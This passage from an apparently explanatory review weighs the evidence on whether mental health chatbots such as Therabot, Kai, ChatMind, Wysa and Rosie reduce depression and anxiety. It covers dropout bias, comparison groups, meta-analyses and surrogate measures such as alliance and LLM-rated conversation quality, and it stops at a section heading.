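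Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging users to return regularly may help more than encouraging long conversations. But improvement could also lead to regular use, since someone whose life is improving may find it easier to keep up a daily habit, and someone who is getting worse may stop opening the app. Slingshot could test its suggestion by sending reminders to a random half of new users. In the Spring Health pilot, links between use and improvement were weak and not significant, but participants had little reason to use the chatbot much more than the hour a week that earned them $50.

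### People who stop answering

Van Swearingen and colleagues don't report how many people filled in Ash's first questionnaire but not the second. They acknowledge that their sample favours users who kept using the app. The median participant used it on 19 of the first 28 days, compared with 11 in a random sample of users. The random sample also includes only people who opened the app in the fourth week, so people who stopped using it earlier are missing from both groups.

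Missing answers can make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot with a PHQ-9 score of 14. In week four, 60 of them answer again and average 10, so the study reports a fall of 4 points. If the 40 who dropped out are still at 14, the average for all 100 people is (60 × 10 + 40 × 14) / 100 = 11.6. The actual fall is 2.4 points, so the missing answers inflated the reported fall by two thirds.

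It is probably too harsh to assume that the people who left did not improve at all. Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Wish You Were Here* with 820 people from three trials of online cognitive behavioural therapy. At the end of treatment, 138 did not fill in the questionnaire, but the researchers reached 55 of them three months later. Those 55 averaged 8.1 on the PHQ-9. Treating them like everyone who had answered gave an estimate of 5.9, and assuming no change since the start gave 13.8. Their actual average was closer to the optimistic estimate, though they had also had three more months to recover.

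The problem is larger in routine care, where fewer people answer. Of the 6,701 users of the Australian service, 36% did not complete the final questionnaire. Karin and colleagues used these people's starting scores and the number of lessons they had finished to estimate that they would have averaged 8.8 on the PHQ-9, compared with 6.3 for those who answered. The average for everyone would then be about 7.2, so ignoring the missing people would make the final average look 0.9 points better than it was.

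Some people drop out because they feel better. *Patient outcomes and session dose in a randomized controlled trial* found no link between dropping out and improvement in a trial of a sleep treatment, but it could include only the dropouts who still filled in questionnaires.

Researchers can reduce the bias from missing questionnaires without tracking down the people who didn't return them. In the 2018 study, an estimate that accounted for starting scores and completed lessons was 7.5, only 8% below the 8.1 that those people later reported. Slingshot has usage records for everyone who filled in Ash's first questionnaire, so it could make a similar estimate for those who never returned the second.

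Spring Health avoided most dropout by paying participants to stay, but Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge that the money may have influenced what people reported about their symptoms. Some participants said they had used the chatbot mainly to reach the threshold for payment.

### Uses of a study without a control group

A small before-and-after study is a good way to find out whether a larger one would work. In one pilot, Spring Health's safety software flagged conversations with 10 of the 125 participants, and a clinician reviewed each within two hours. None required a phone call. A public version would probably produce more serious alerts, because the pilot excluded people with recent thoughts of self-harm.

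Developers also learn what to fix. The first group of participants wanted more guidance on how long a session should last, so Spring Health introduced timed sessions, and later groups complained when the timer cut them off in mid-discussion. Of seven first impressions measured in the pilot, three correlated with greater improvement in depression and anxiety: that the replies were personal (a correlation of 0.29), that the chatbot was professional (0.25) and that it understood the user's concerns (0.22). Optimistic people may both rate a chatbot kindly and report feeling better, so whether these qualities help users improve still needs testing.

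The design can also give an early warning. Scores usually fall without treatment, so an average that stays flat or rises over several weeks is a reason to stop and investigate. A count of users who became reliably worse would be a further warning, but neither paper reports one.

A pilot can help researchers decide how large a randomised trial should be, if they don't mistake its effect size for the chatbot's effect. A trial needs about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. But if chatbot users improve by 0.32 and people on the waiting list improve by 0.23, the difference is only 0.09, and the trial needs about 1,900 people per group.

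## Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures how much better chatbot users did than a comparison group, so the result depends on what that group received. Users in the Spring Health pilot improved only slightly more than people on a typical waiting list do. The same improvement might have been less than people seeing a therapist would make.

### What the comparison group does to the answer

Suppose PHQ-9 scores fall by an average of 4.5 points among people who use a therapy chatbot for eight weeks. The table shows what four trials of this chatbot would find, each with a different comparison group. The falls in score are invented, though their order is plausible. The standard deviation is 6. The last column gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

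| Comparison group | Its own fall in PHQ-9 | Chatbot's advantage | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Self-help e-book | 3 | 1.5 | 250 |
| General-purpose chatbot | 4 | 0.5 | 2,300 |
| Human therapist | 5.5 | −1 | 570 |

A waiting-list control group accounts for the improvement that happens without treatment, but not for the effect of receiving something. People given an app may feel hopeful because help has arrived. People told to wait may be disappointed, or stop looking for help elsewhere because treatment is coming.

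An e-book gives the comparison group similar information and some of the same hope as the mental health chatbot, but takes less of their time. A general-purpose chatbot also lets them type out their troubles and get a friendly answer, so any remaining difference in outcomes comes from the therapeutic design, which developers of mental health chatbots say they add. A comparison with a therapist can show whether the chatbot could replace one, provided that the therapy worked in that trial.

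The sample sizes help to explain why waiting lists are popular. They need the fewest people and usually produce the largest effect.

Blinding is also difficult. In a drug trial, both groups can take identical-looking pills, so patients don't know whether theirs contains the drug. Participants in a chatbot trial know whether they are using a chatbot or are on a waiting list. Since they also fill in the questionnaires, their hopes and disappointments can directly affect the scores.

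Researchers can blind participants when both groups get a chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a version of Woebot with generative elements or a rule-based version for two weeks, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. This design can show which of two chatbots is better, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

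### From Woebot to the current trials

*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features*, a 2025 review, describes a 2017 study of Woebot as the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot. In that study, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university's social media site. They gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and pointed the others to an e-book on depression. According to the 2025 review, the effect size was about 0.44 for depression, and anxiety did not differ between the groups. With only 70 people, the margin of error is nearly 0.5 in either direction, so larger trials were needed to establish whether Woebot reduces depression.

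Many later trials also recruited student volunteers, had them use the chatbot for a few weeks, relied on self-report and had no blinding. Five more recent trials cover a wider range of comparison groups and lengths.

- Therabot is a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, with colleagues, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list.
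- Kai is a generative chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (336), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328).
- ChatMind offers structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, in which people work out what they want to change and find a small next step. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared three weeks of ChatMind (44 people) with ChatGPT (60) and with questionnaires only (43).
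- Wysa is an older self-help chatbot with a library of prepared content. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, tested it for 12 weeks with 76 patients on the waiting lists of public talking-therapy services in London.
- Rosie answers questions about health from pregnant women and new parents. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports a year-long trial by Norell and colleagues with 400 participants, half of whom joined a children's book club instead.

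The table gives the difference in depression scores between each chatbot's users and the comparison group. A negative number means the chatbot did better. The 95% confidence interval, in brackets, is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Measured after | Difference in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | −3.50 |
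| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | −1.99 (−2.63 to −1.35) |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | −2.67 (−4.74 to −0.60) |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | −0.19 (−2.59 to 2.20) |
| Wysa | Usual care | 12 weeks | 0.28 (−2.82 to 3.37) |
| Rosie | Children's book club | 12 months | −0.23 (−1.05 to 0.59) |

The three clear benefits all come from comparisons with people who received nothing.

### Therabot and the waiting list

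Gallagher reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and by 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, so the waiting-list group improved 43% as much. By the eighth week the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, and the waiting-list group had improved 53% as much. A before-and-after study of the Therabot users alone would have attributed all of their improvement to the chatbot.

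The remaining difference of 3.5 points is still large. With a standard deviation of 6, the effect size would be about 0.6, at the top of the 0.11 to 0.61 range that Kuta and colleagues cite for psychotherapies for depression. The difference was slightly larger (3.71 points) four weeks after treatment ended, which is evidence against the benefit being a short-lived effect of trying a new app.

People who respond to an advertisement for an AI therapy trial probably hope to get the AI, so those who had to wait may have been disappointed, which would make the chatbot look better. The participants also had more serious symptoms than the volunteers in many chatbot trials, which gave them more room to improve, and that part of the advantage would be real. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, all 210 had clinically significant symptoms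 of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

Dartmouth's press release *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the trial as consisting of 106 people diagnosed with these conditions, but 106 is the number in the Therabot group alone. "Diagnosed" also seems too strong, since a high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis.

Waiting-list trials don't always find an effect on symptoms. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, assigned 486 American students to use an app called Flourish or join a waiting list for six weeks. Flourish users reported more positive feelings (an effect size of 0.33 at week six) and slightly less loneliness, but the groups did not differ in depression or anxiety. Three of the six researchers work for the company behind Flourish or hold shares in it.

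### Kai and group therapy

Shoshani and colleagues ran by far the largest of these trials. After 12 weeks, GAD-7 anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower in the Kai group than in the group therapy group and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore had almost the same effect on anxiety as waiting, so Kai's advantage over it is weak evidence that AI outperforms human therapists.

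The group therapy consisted of weekly 90-minute sessions led by licensed psychologists, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026). Such a programme would normally be expected to help, but in this trial it didn't help with anxiety, so doing better than group therapy on anxiety was no harder than doing better than a waiting list. In *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani suggested to HCPLive that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students during a prolonged period of stress in Israel, and advised against concluding that AI is better than therapy. On depression, Kai and group therapy did not differ after statistical adjustment.

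Some trials that compare a chatbot with therapy aim to show noninferiority, meaning that the chatbot is not worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a 2025 review, cites a trial in which four weeks of Woebot were noninferior to a clinician-led CBT group. Without an untreated group, such a result can't show whether both treatments worked or neither did. The waiting list in Kai's trial is valuable for this reason.

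The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, lists a second experiment that compares the chatbot with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

HCPLive also reports that among students who had clinical anxiety at the start, 57.9% of the Kai group left the clinical range, compared with 14.4% after group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. A difference of about 2 points on a 21-point scale seems too small to explain such a large gap.

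If final scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, shares of 57.9% and 9.8% imply that the two averages differ by about 1.5 standard deviations. Among people who all started with clinical anxiety, the standard deviation at the end might be 3.5 to 4 points, so the averages would differ by 5 or 6 points, well over twice the average difference for the whole trial.

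Both figures can be right if the benefit went almost entirely to the clinically anxious students. Suppose they made up 40% of the sample and improved by 5.4 points more than similar students on the waiting list. They would then account for the whole average difference of about 2.2 points (0.4 × 5.4), and the other students would have gained nothing. This is possible because students with mild anxiety had less room to improve. The average change among the clinically anxious students would help test this explanation.

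The 9.8% on the waiting list is also surprisingly low. If a population has a mean GAD-7 score of 8 and a standard deviation of 5, and two scores from the same person correlate at 0.74, as Karin and colleagues found, then a student who first scores 12 can expect to score about 11 the next time. That student has roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below the usual cut-off of 10 without any treatment. Stress in Israel may have kept students' anxiety high, or the analysis may have counted students who never returned the questionnaire as still anxious.

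Students can also leave the clinical range with a change far too small to be reliable, so the average difference of 2.15 points (an effect size of about 0.4) better summarises Kai's effect on anxiety.

Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups, which is evidence against the idea that Kai users reported improvement on other measures just to please the researchers. Users with that motive would probably have reported improvement in post-traumatic stress too. This evidence is not conclusive, because they may have expected an everyday support chatbot to help with worry but not with trauma.

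HCPLive notes that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot. It also reports that 61% of the Kai group were still using it at the end. The gains in well-being and life satisfaction were still present three months later, but Dolan and Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, both report that many students had stopped responding by then, which makes the later figures much less reliable than those from week 12.

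### ChatMind and ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues asked people in both chatbot groups to hold nine conversations over three weeks. ChatMind led its users through structured sessions. The ChatGPT group talked for at least ten minutes each time about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. The remaining participants only filled in the questionnaires, and the researchers told them not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

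Compared with this last group, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. The estimated benefit of ChatMind's therapeutic design was therefore 0.2 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's, so either could be better by a margin that would matter to patients. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect size of 1.24, which they took from a trial of therapy with human therapists and which is larger than almost any realistic difference between two chatbots.

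Participants' knowledge of their treatment should have helped ChatMind. Its users knew they had a therapy app, and some participants had joined through notifications in a wellness app from the same parent company. All participants got free access to ChatMind after the trial as a reward, so they presumably had some interest in it. ChatMind still did no better, although only 39% of its users completed all the sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

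Even the advantage over questionnaires alone is fragile. The corrected p-value for ChatMind was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which only detect an effect in the expected direction. The usual two-sided tests with the same correction would give about 0.09. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the control group on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, which also covers how far depression interferes with daily life. PHQ-9 scores in the control group rose by 0.64 points over the three weeks, so about a quarter of ChatMind's advantage comes from that group getting slightly worse.

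The paper gives contradictory drop-out figures. According to the text, 28 of the 44 ChatMind users, 36 of the 60 ChatGPT users and 28 of the 43 controls completed the final survey. The table of participants lists 29, 28 and 19 drop-outs, which would leave 15, 32 and 24 people. The paper's test for unequal drop-out matches the table. If the table is right, the ChatMind result is based on final answers from 15 people.

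Nobody appears to have rated the conversations. Therapists could have read a sample of both kinds, without knowing the source, and judged whether ChatMind's sessions looked like better therapy. Because PHQ-9 scores changed by nearly the same amount in both groups, a clear preference for ChatMind's sessions would have been rare direct evidence on whether good ratings go with good outcomes.

### Two trials without a benefit

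Wysa's trial and Rosie's trial both found no effect on depression, but for very different reasons.

Meinert and colleagues aimed to recruit 480 patients, enough to detect a 2-point difference on the PHQ-9 while allowing for some drop-out. Approval delays cut recruitment from seven months to four and a half. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and randomised 76 in a 2:1 ratio to Wysa or a control group. Thirty dropped out, leaving 30 Wysa users and 16 controls.

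PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, but the trial had too few participants to show whether Wysa works. The confidence interval for the difference includes a benefit of 2.8 points and a harm of 3.4, so it doesn't rule out the 2-point benefit that the researchers had planned to detect.

Patients in both groups received ordinary therapy during the 12 weeks, almost six sessions on average, so the control group was not a typical waiting list. The trial tested whether Wysa adds anything to therapy, which is a relevant question for a health service but a much harder test than the one Therabot faced. Among the 46 people who remained, the two groups also differed in ways that could hide or create an effect. Wysa users had spent an average of 87 days on the waiting list, against 43 for the controls.

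Norell and colleagues' trial of Rosie is much more informative about average effects. It had 400 participants and ran for a year. The confidence interval for depression excludes a benefit of more than about 1 point. The result for anxiety was similar, with a difference of 0.10 points on the GAD-7 (−0.77 to 0.96).

However, most participants had few symptoms at the start. Gallagher reports a median initial PHQ-9 score of 3, which left half of the participants almost no room to improve. Rosie was also not designed as therapy. Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues (2024) call it a health education chatbot in *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*. A good answer about infant sleep may be valuable without affecting a depression score. The trial is strong evidence that a health information chatbot doesn't reduce average symptoms among mostly well parents, but weak evidence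 about therapy chatbots for people with depression.

The comparison group received a children's book every month and could contact the study's staff, which Norell and colleagues suggest may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Chatbot users earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so they may have used Rosie differently than they would have without payment.

### How researchers pool trials

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of several trials into a weighted average. If trial *i* has effect size gᵢ and standard error sᵢ, the usual calculation is

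pooled effect = Σ wᵢ × gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects from one trial to another. When τ is 0, all trials estimate the same effect and large trials dominate, because their standard errors are small. When τ is large, the weights become more equal, since each trial then tells the researchers about a different situation.

Suppose a trial with 30 people per group finds an effect size of 0.8, and another with 300 per group finds 0.3. If τ, the standard deviation of true effects across trials, is 0, the pooled effect is 0.35. If τ is 0.3, the pooled effect is 0.49, because the small trial gets much more weight. Small trials with large effects can raise a pooled estimate in this way when true effects vary, and small trials are more likely to go unpublished when they find no effect.

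A 2023 meta-analysis of 15 chatbot trials by Han Li, Renwen Zhang and colleagues found an effect size of 0.64 for depression. Zhong and colleagues pooled 18 trials in 2024 and found 0.26, with no detectable effect at three months. The interval around the first estimate runs from 0.17 to 1.12, which includes the second, so the two results don't clearly conflict. Pooling varied trials produces wide intervals like this. The 2023 review also found larger effects among people with clinical or near-clinical symptoms, so the pooled estimate depends on the mix of participants as well as the mix of chatbots.

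Other meta-analyses fall between these two or slightly below. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot.

| Trials pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 32 trials of all kinds of chatbot, to 2022 | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.36) |
| CBT chatbots (10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety) | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| 20 trials of generative AI | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
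| Students, chatbot against little or nothing (3 and 4 trials) | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| Students, chatbot against another chatbot (2 trials) | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56) |

The figures for the 32 trials come from *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 overview of reviews. Those for CBT chatbots come from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises the meta-analysis of generative AI. The student figures come from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*.

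### Why the pooled results differ

Much of the spread probably comes from the comparison groups. Of the 32 trials, 13 used a passive control such as a waiting list, eight used an information control, nine used an active control and one used a control that matched the attention participants got. If chatbots beat passive controls by 0.4, information and attention controls by 0.3 and active controls by 0.1, an unweighted average over these 31 trials would be 0.28, close to the published 0.29. The pooled figure would then depend on which controls researchers happened to use, and a different mix of trials would give a different figure for the same chatbots.

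Shao and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two kinds of comparison separately. Their estimate of 0.41 for depression applies to students who would otherwise have been on a waiting list or received similarly little support. With a standard deviation of 6, it corresponds to about 2.5 points on the PHQ-9. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

The comparisons with another chatbot come from two British trials of MYLO, a rule-based program that asks people questions about their problems. Both compared it with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns users' statements back into questions. On average MYLO did slightly worse, but the interval runs from a large disadvantage to a substantial advantage, and Shao and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain. The trials can't show that therapeutic design is useless, but there is little evidence that it helps. A review that searched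 to August 2026 found only two usable trials on this question, both in students.

Shao and colleagues separated the trials into groups, which left few in each. They list ten main trials, of which five were in either depression analysis. Several of the others, including the 2017 Woebot trial, did not report the averages and standard deviations that the method requires. The Kai trial included 664 of the students in the comparison with little or no treatment, so it probably determines most of the result. One of the four anxiety trials, which tested a chatbot called Tess, counted only students still taking part in week eight.

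The Kai trial may also explain the sharp disagreement on anxiety. The CBT meta-analysis found an effect of 0.03 in 1,161 people, with no sign that results differed between trials. It almost certainly did not include the Kai trial, because an effect of about 0.4 in more than half as many people would have raised the average and made the trials look inconsistent. Evidence that chatbots reduce anxiety therefore depends heavily on one trial, run by the chatbot's chief psychologist during a national crisis. An independent repeat in a calmer setting would be more useful than another meta-analysis.

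The result for generative AI is the most relevant to current chatbots but the least certain. Yesil reports that 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. When the researchers used a stricter method that allows for uncertainty about how much the trials differ, the interval for depression widened to −0.04 to 0.46 and no longer excluded zero. The original estimate of 0.21 corresponds to only about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9.

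Few of the trials followed people for more than three months, partly because waiting lists usually end with the treatment period. Once the controls get the chatbot, as Kai's waiting list did, no comparison group remains. Natural recovery also narrows the gap between groups. If about half of untreated people with depression recover within a year, a chatbot that only speeds up recovery will show a difference after eight weeks and little or none after twelve months. Its users would still have benefited from several better months, but a single follow-up at the end of the year would miss this.

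### Better conversation and larger effects

Yesil reports that generative chatbots engaged users more and showed greater empathy than rule-based systems. However, the pooled effect on depression is 0.21 for generative AI, compared with 0.29 for the 32 older trials, most of which Kuta and colleagues describe as tests of retrieval-based chatbots. This suggests that better conversation may not lead to larger benefits.

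This comparison is rough because the newer trials may have used tougher comparison groups, included healthier people or lasted for different periods, and the two intervals overlap. Therabot, the generative chatbot with the largest effect, also had the easiest comparison group. A large advantage for generative chatbots should still be visible despite these differences, but none has appeared so far.

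A direct test would randomly assign people to a generative or a scripted chatbot with the same therapeutic content. The double-blind Woebot trial did this with about 160 people, but a direct test would need to be longer and much larger. Detecting a 0.1 standard deviation advantage for the generative version would take about 1,600 people per group. Kai's developers recruited 995 students for one trial, so a few companies working together could recruit enough people, though none would gain much from finding that its scripted product was just as good.

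## Studies that link conversations to changes in symptoms

Another way to test whether good conversation helps is to score chatbot users' conversations and check whether users whose conversations scored higher recovered more. No published study appears to have done this with BLEU, ROUGE-L or perplexity, and very few, if any, have done it with ratings from LLM judges.

Few researchers collect both kinds of data. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers on large language models in mental health care, counts 37 that focused on technical feasibility. Only four measured effects on treatment-related outcomes, such as whether patients kept to their treatment, and only two of those included people with a diagnosis.

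### What a surrogate measure has to do

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug in a preliminary phase. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

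Extra heartbeats predicted death, but they were a bad surrogate for it because suppressing them with certain drugs increased deaths. A good surrogate must track the outcome from person to person, and a treatment that improves the surrogate must also improve the outcome. A text metric for chatbots is therefore a good surrogate only if users whose conversations score higher recover more, and versions of the chatbot that score higher help people more.

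A score can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose clinicians rate conversations with an old and a new version of a chatbot from 1 to 5. Talkative users give the chatbot more to respond to, so their conversations get higher ratings. These users also tend to recover faster, whatever the chatbot writes.

| | Average rating | Average fall in PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, reserved users | 2 | 3 |
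| Old version, talkative users | 3 | 5 |
| New version, reserved users | 3 | 3 |
| New version, talkative users | 4 | 5 |

If the four groups are equally large, the correlation between these averages is 0.71. But the new version raises every rating by one point without helping anyone.

### Alliance and engagement in the Kai trial

The trial of Kai against group therapy and a waiting list also examined why some Kai users improved more than others. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students rated Kai's warmth, empathy and professionalism on 15 items adapted from a scale for human counsellors. The researchers treated these ratings as a measure of working alliance. They also recorded usage, which averaged 83 minutes and about 19 messages a week.

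Shoshani and colleagues analysed these data with a path model, a set of equations in which the researchers specify which variable influences which. In its simplest form, the model is

engagement = a × alliance + other influences

change in symptoms = b × engagement + other influences

where all variables are in standard deviations. The estimate of *a* was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.43) and the estimate of *b* was −0.58 (−0.69 to −0.46). Students who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher therefore tended to use Kai 0.31 standard deviations more, and greater use went with a larger fall in symptoms. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of alliance through engagement, −0.18. The abstract of the journal article presents −0.58 as the link between alliance and improvement, but ReachMD gives −0.18 for the indirect path, which fits only if −0.58 belongs to engagement.

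These figures don't show that a stronger alliance or more use caused the improvement. The researchers randomized who got Kai, but not how much students used it or how warm they found it. The direction of influence is also an assumption of the model. The same correlations would fit a reversed chain equally well, in which students who felt better used Kai more, and those who used it more came to like it.

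A hidden common cause could also produce the pattern. If using Kai had no effect, but students' motivation to get well correlated at 0.76 with both use and improvement, then use and improvement would still correlate at 0.58 (0.76 × 0.76). A correlation of 0.76 is very high for any one trait, so motivation alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, but several weaker influences together could explain a good part of it.

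Loneliness may be one of them. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 977 students, very lonely students used Kai about twice as much as students who were not lonely, and loneliness also predicted greater improvement. The researchers conclude that engagement fully accounts for the link between vulnerabilities such as loneliness and reduced anxiety, but they base this on the same kind of unrandomised analysis. Most of the students were probably also in the original trial, since the group sizes and results are very similar, and the paper is therefore not independent confirmation.

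*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey, also found a link between alliance and frequency of use, with a correlation of 0.26 among 266 people. It draws no conclusion about which influences the other.

Neither alliance nor engagement measures the quality of what the chatbot wrote. A student may find a chatbot warm because it agrees with everything, while a clinician reading the transcript might rate it poorly. Randomly assigning students to a warmer or more neutral version of Kai would be a better test. If the warmer version raised alliance and use but symptoms fell equally in both groups, alliance would be a poor surrogate for recovery.

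### Depression scores and ChatGPT histories

A much larger study includes the conversation text that the Kai analysis lacks. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed the PHQ-8. They compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more with the 571 who scored lower. A language model labelled the conversations by topic and by what the user wanted.

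| | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT recommends a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% |

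The support figures come from a subset in which half the conversations were about health, and the last row covers only exchanges about health. People with more symptoms also used more first-person pronouns (31 per 1,000 words, compared with 25) and slightly more absolute words. They sought support about twice as often, but ChatGPT was hardly more likely to point them to a professional.

The users' language was only weakly informative about an individual's symptoms. The researchers' best model used counts of word categories in the users' messages. Given one random person with a score of 10 or more and one with a lower score, it would pick the higher scorer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its standard setting, the model flagged about half of the people with scores of 10 or more. Only 34% of the people it flagged had scores that high, compared with 25% if people were flagged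 at random.

The study is more useful as a warning about scores for a chatbot's replies. The language model also rated how uncritically ChatGPT agreed with users, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.58 for people with more symptoms and 1.42 for the others, a statistically significant difference. After Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the version of ChatGPT and the users' characteristics, the difference shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The unadjusted difference is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT flatters depressed people or that flattery makes people depressed. The adjusted analysis gave each conversation equal weight instead of each person, which may account for some of the drop. Differences in what people talked about probably explain much of the rest.

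The same problem would affect a BLEU score or an empathy rating. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, which depends partly on how depressed the user is, so a score for the replies partly reflects the user's depression.

Participants filled in the PHQ-8 only once, so the study can't show who was recovering. Two people with a score of 12 look identical in the data, even if one had fallen from 18 and the other had risen from 6. The study also can't show whether depression leads people to use ChatGPT, using ChatGPT makes them depressed, or something else, such as a divorce, causes both. Sehgal and colleagues say they cannot infer any effect of ChatGPT on symptoms.

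The PHQ-8 covers only two weeks, while the typical conversation history covered 13 months. When the researchers kept only conversations from the 90 days before the survey, the differences were about the same or slightly larger. A second PHQ-8 two months later would have let them test whether particular kinds of conversation came before improvement.

### How a crisis chat ended

Crisis Text Line, an American service in which volunteers counsel people by text message, has data on far more conversations about distress. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, used its records to predict which volunteers would improve with experience. To measure how well each conversation had gone, they had a language model rate its last six turns from 1 to 5. The rating was high if the texter seemed calmer and supported, and low if the texter was still in distress or had abruptly stopped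 replying.

The researchers checked the ratings in several ways. In one check, a researcher read 50 pairs of conversations and picked the one in each pair that had ended better, agreeing with the model on 47 pairs. But the two conversations in each pair were at least two points apart, so the test doesn't show whether the model can separate a 3 from a 4. The service's privacy rules prevented the researchers from using outside annotators.

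The researchers also searched for standard phrases that counsellors send when a texter goes quiet, such as asking whether they have stepped away from their phone. These signs of disengagement correlated at 0.47 with the model's ratings. The model gave 94% of the disengaged conversations a 3 or lower, compared with 48% of all conversations in the study's main dataset. This is reasonable evidence that the model recognises an abrupt ending, but the standard phrases often occur in the six turns that the model read, which makes the endings easier to recognise.

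Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether ratings were consistent for each counsellor. They averaged each counsellor's ratings over 25 early conversations and again over another 25, and the two averages correlated at 0.45. The correlation between averages from different counsellors was 0.009. Because the service assigns texters to counsellors at random, easier texters are unlikely to explain the consistency. The ratings therefore depend partly on who is replying, which the comparison of ChatGPT users could not establish.

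A conversation that ends well does not show that the texter has recovered. Someone may thank a counsellor politely and feel no better an hour later, and someone else may stop replying because their phone has died. The researchers did not use the follow-up surveys that texters can fill in, though they suggest doing so if enough people respond.

Those surveys could support a strong test of the surrogate. For each counsellor, researchers could average the model's ratings and the texters' later reports, then correlate the two averages across hundreds of counsellors. Each counsellor would stand in for a different chatbot. Random assignment would remove most differences between their texters, though presumably only among counsellors working at the same time of day. A clear correlation would show that counsellors who produce better endings also leave texters better off. This would be better evidence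 than exists for any score discussed so far, though it would not prove the same for chatbots.

### Studies with both ratings and outcomes

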